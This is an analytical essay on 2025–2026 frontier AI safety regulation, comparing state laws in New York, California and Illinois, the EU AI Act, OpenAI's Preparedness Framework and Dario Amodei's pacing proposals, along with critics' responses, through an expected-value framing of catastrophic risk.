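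Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but had it rewritten, complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and drops the ban on unreasonable risk. It also doesn't count falls in share prices as damage.

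### Companies choose the limit, and auditors check it

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put most of the duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities and how it reduces the risk when a model reaches them. Neither law sets these capability thresholds, so the company in effect chooses the decision criterion.

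New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, including for breaking the company's own framework. A company that promises little is therefore less likely to be fined than one that promises a lot. The fines also aren't tied to expected harm. A $1 million fine equals the expected loss from a 1-in-10-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster.

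Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds an outside check by requiring large developers to have a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement doesn't start until 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Under the version that the state senate sent to the house (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), auditors report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any important deviations and assess its internal controls. The company may not make their pay depend on the result.

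*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes these compliance audits as confirming that companies meet their own standards. Even if an auditor found that a company had done everything it promised, the public would still not know whether the remaining chance of catastrophe was 0.05% or 5%.

The sponsors' stated reasons come closest to the weak precautionary principle. State senator Mary Edly-Allen wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as quoted by the Illinois Senate Democrats. Representative Daniel Didech told reporters that governments had neither banned earlier technologies nor taken a hands-off approach to them, according to the Daily Herald. Neither sponsor relied on an estimate of how likely a catastrophe was, and they hardly needed one because the rules cost so little.

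In the worked example, the three laws fall between no rule and testing. They don't let a state stop a dangerous release, but they could supply information about p and about how well safeguards work. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York requires it within 72 hours. Both states receive regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions. This approach suits a government that expects to learn more before making a larger decision, but it works less well if the first informative incident is itself the catastrophe.

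### The EU's duties and OpenAI's thresholds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Those are most of the inputs an expected-value calculation needs, but the Act doesn't tell companies to multiply them or compare the result with a model's benefits. The Act uses "systemic risk" for risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The term covers large effects on the EU market, including reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely.

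The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not define how much mitigation is sufficient.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to define tiers of risk, decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable with a margin for error, and go ahead with a model only if all of them are. This caps risk, because a company can't release a model that exceeds the limit, however large its benefits. But as in the American laws, each company proposes its own limit, although the Commission's AI Office can question it.

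OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is an example of such a limit. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the threshold in the state laws. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases the model. At the higher "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

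These thresholds are based on a model's abilities instead of the probability of a catastrophe. An evaluator can test whether a model helps a novice, but nobody can test whether it has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The policy resembles maximin in that a dangerous ability triggers safeguards however rarely anyone would misuse it. It differs from maximin in that the company may release the model after making the disaster less likely, and the company decides how much less likely is enough.

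OpenAI's framework compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the weakness of marginal-risk measures described earlier. But OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, it must publicly acknowledge doing so and find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Relaxing them is reasonable if the competitor's release has already made a disaster about as likely as it would be if OpenAI relaxed its requirements too. If several companies reason this way, however, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

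### Amodei's November 2026 proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to take over part of this judgement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five elements for legislation:

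- risk assessments
- independent testing and auditing
- outside evaluators inside the companies
- a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI
- pacing the frontier as a whole

Two of these would amount to decision rules. Under the first, the government could block a release, or even a company's internal training run, if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Under the second, meant to pace the frontier, an agency would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the combination "something close to a license to train". Together they are another cap on risk, with an official instead of a company deciding how much is acceptable. Lifland supports the power to block but expects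 disputed judgement calls because the science of AI risk assessment is so undeveloped.

The speed limit requires no estimate of risk. It would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. The wait could be worthwhile for the same reason as other temporary precautions, if people use it to study the new model. An agency could also lengthen the wait as evidence came in.

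Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the longer wait would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If advanced AI would halve a yearly death rate of 1%, as assumed earlier, a delay that long adds 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points to the average person's risk of death. To be worthwhile, the wait would have to reduce extinction risk by about the same amount, though, as before, the reduction needed is probably smaller.

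Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and a belief that companies can build it safely. Amodei objects to treating AI risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". In the worked example, this is a claim about how much of the risk safeguards remove. If they remove 90%, testing beats a halt until p reaches 17%.

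Lifland thinks that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States could not slow down for that long on its own without losing its lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if that failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that everything will turn out well if everyone does their job. Both critics could accept Amodei's estimate of the danger and still want much stricter rules, because they expect less from the safeguards.

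OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar to Amodei's capability thresholds on the same day. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only after proving their safeguards. That puts the burden of proof on developers, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do, but only for the next step in capability rather than for AI as a whole. Parekh points out that OpenAI's essay doesn't mention enforcement or any role for government.

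Any such limit also needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a great deal in what they can do and how dangerous they are.

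### Sacks's criticism

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules their smaller competitors can't afford. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* as saying that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks had told CBS News in September that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). That remark suggests a low p, and at a low enough p the worked example also favours no rule.

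Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies, whatever the value of p. A $50 million compliance bill would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.05% from one that earns $100 billion. If the rule drove out competitors, AI's benefits would be smaller or would reach fewer people, and an analyst should count that loss. In the worked example, suppose this loss lowered the value of the good outcome under testing from 92 to 85. Testing would then need a p of about 0.5% to beat no rule, up from 0.25%. At the probabilities most AI experts give, testing would still beat no rule, but by a smaller margin.

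Legislators can also avoid much of the cost by exempting smaller companies, as California and New York did with their $500 million revenue threshold. But the exempt companies' models then get less scrutiny, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and modify. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need a separate law.
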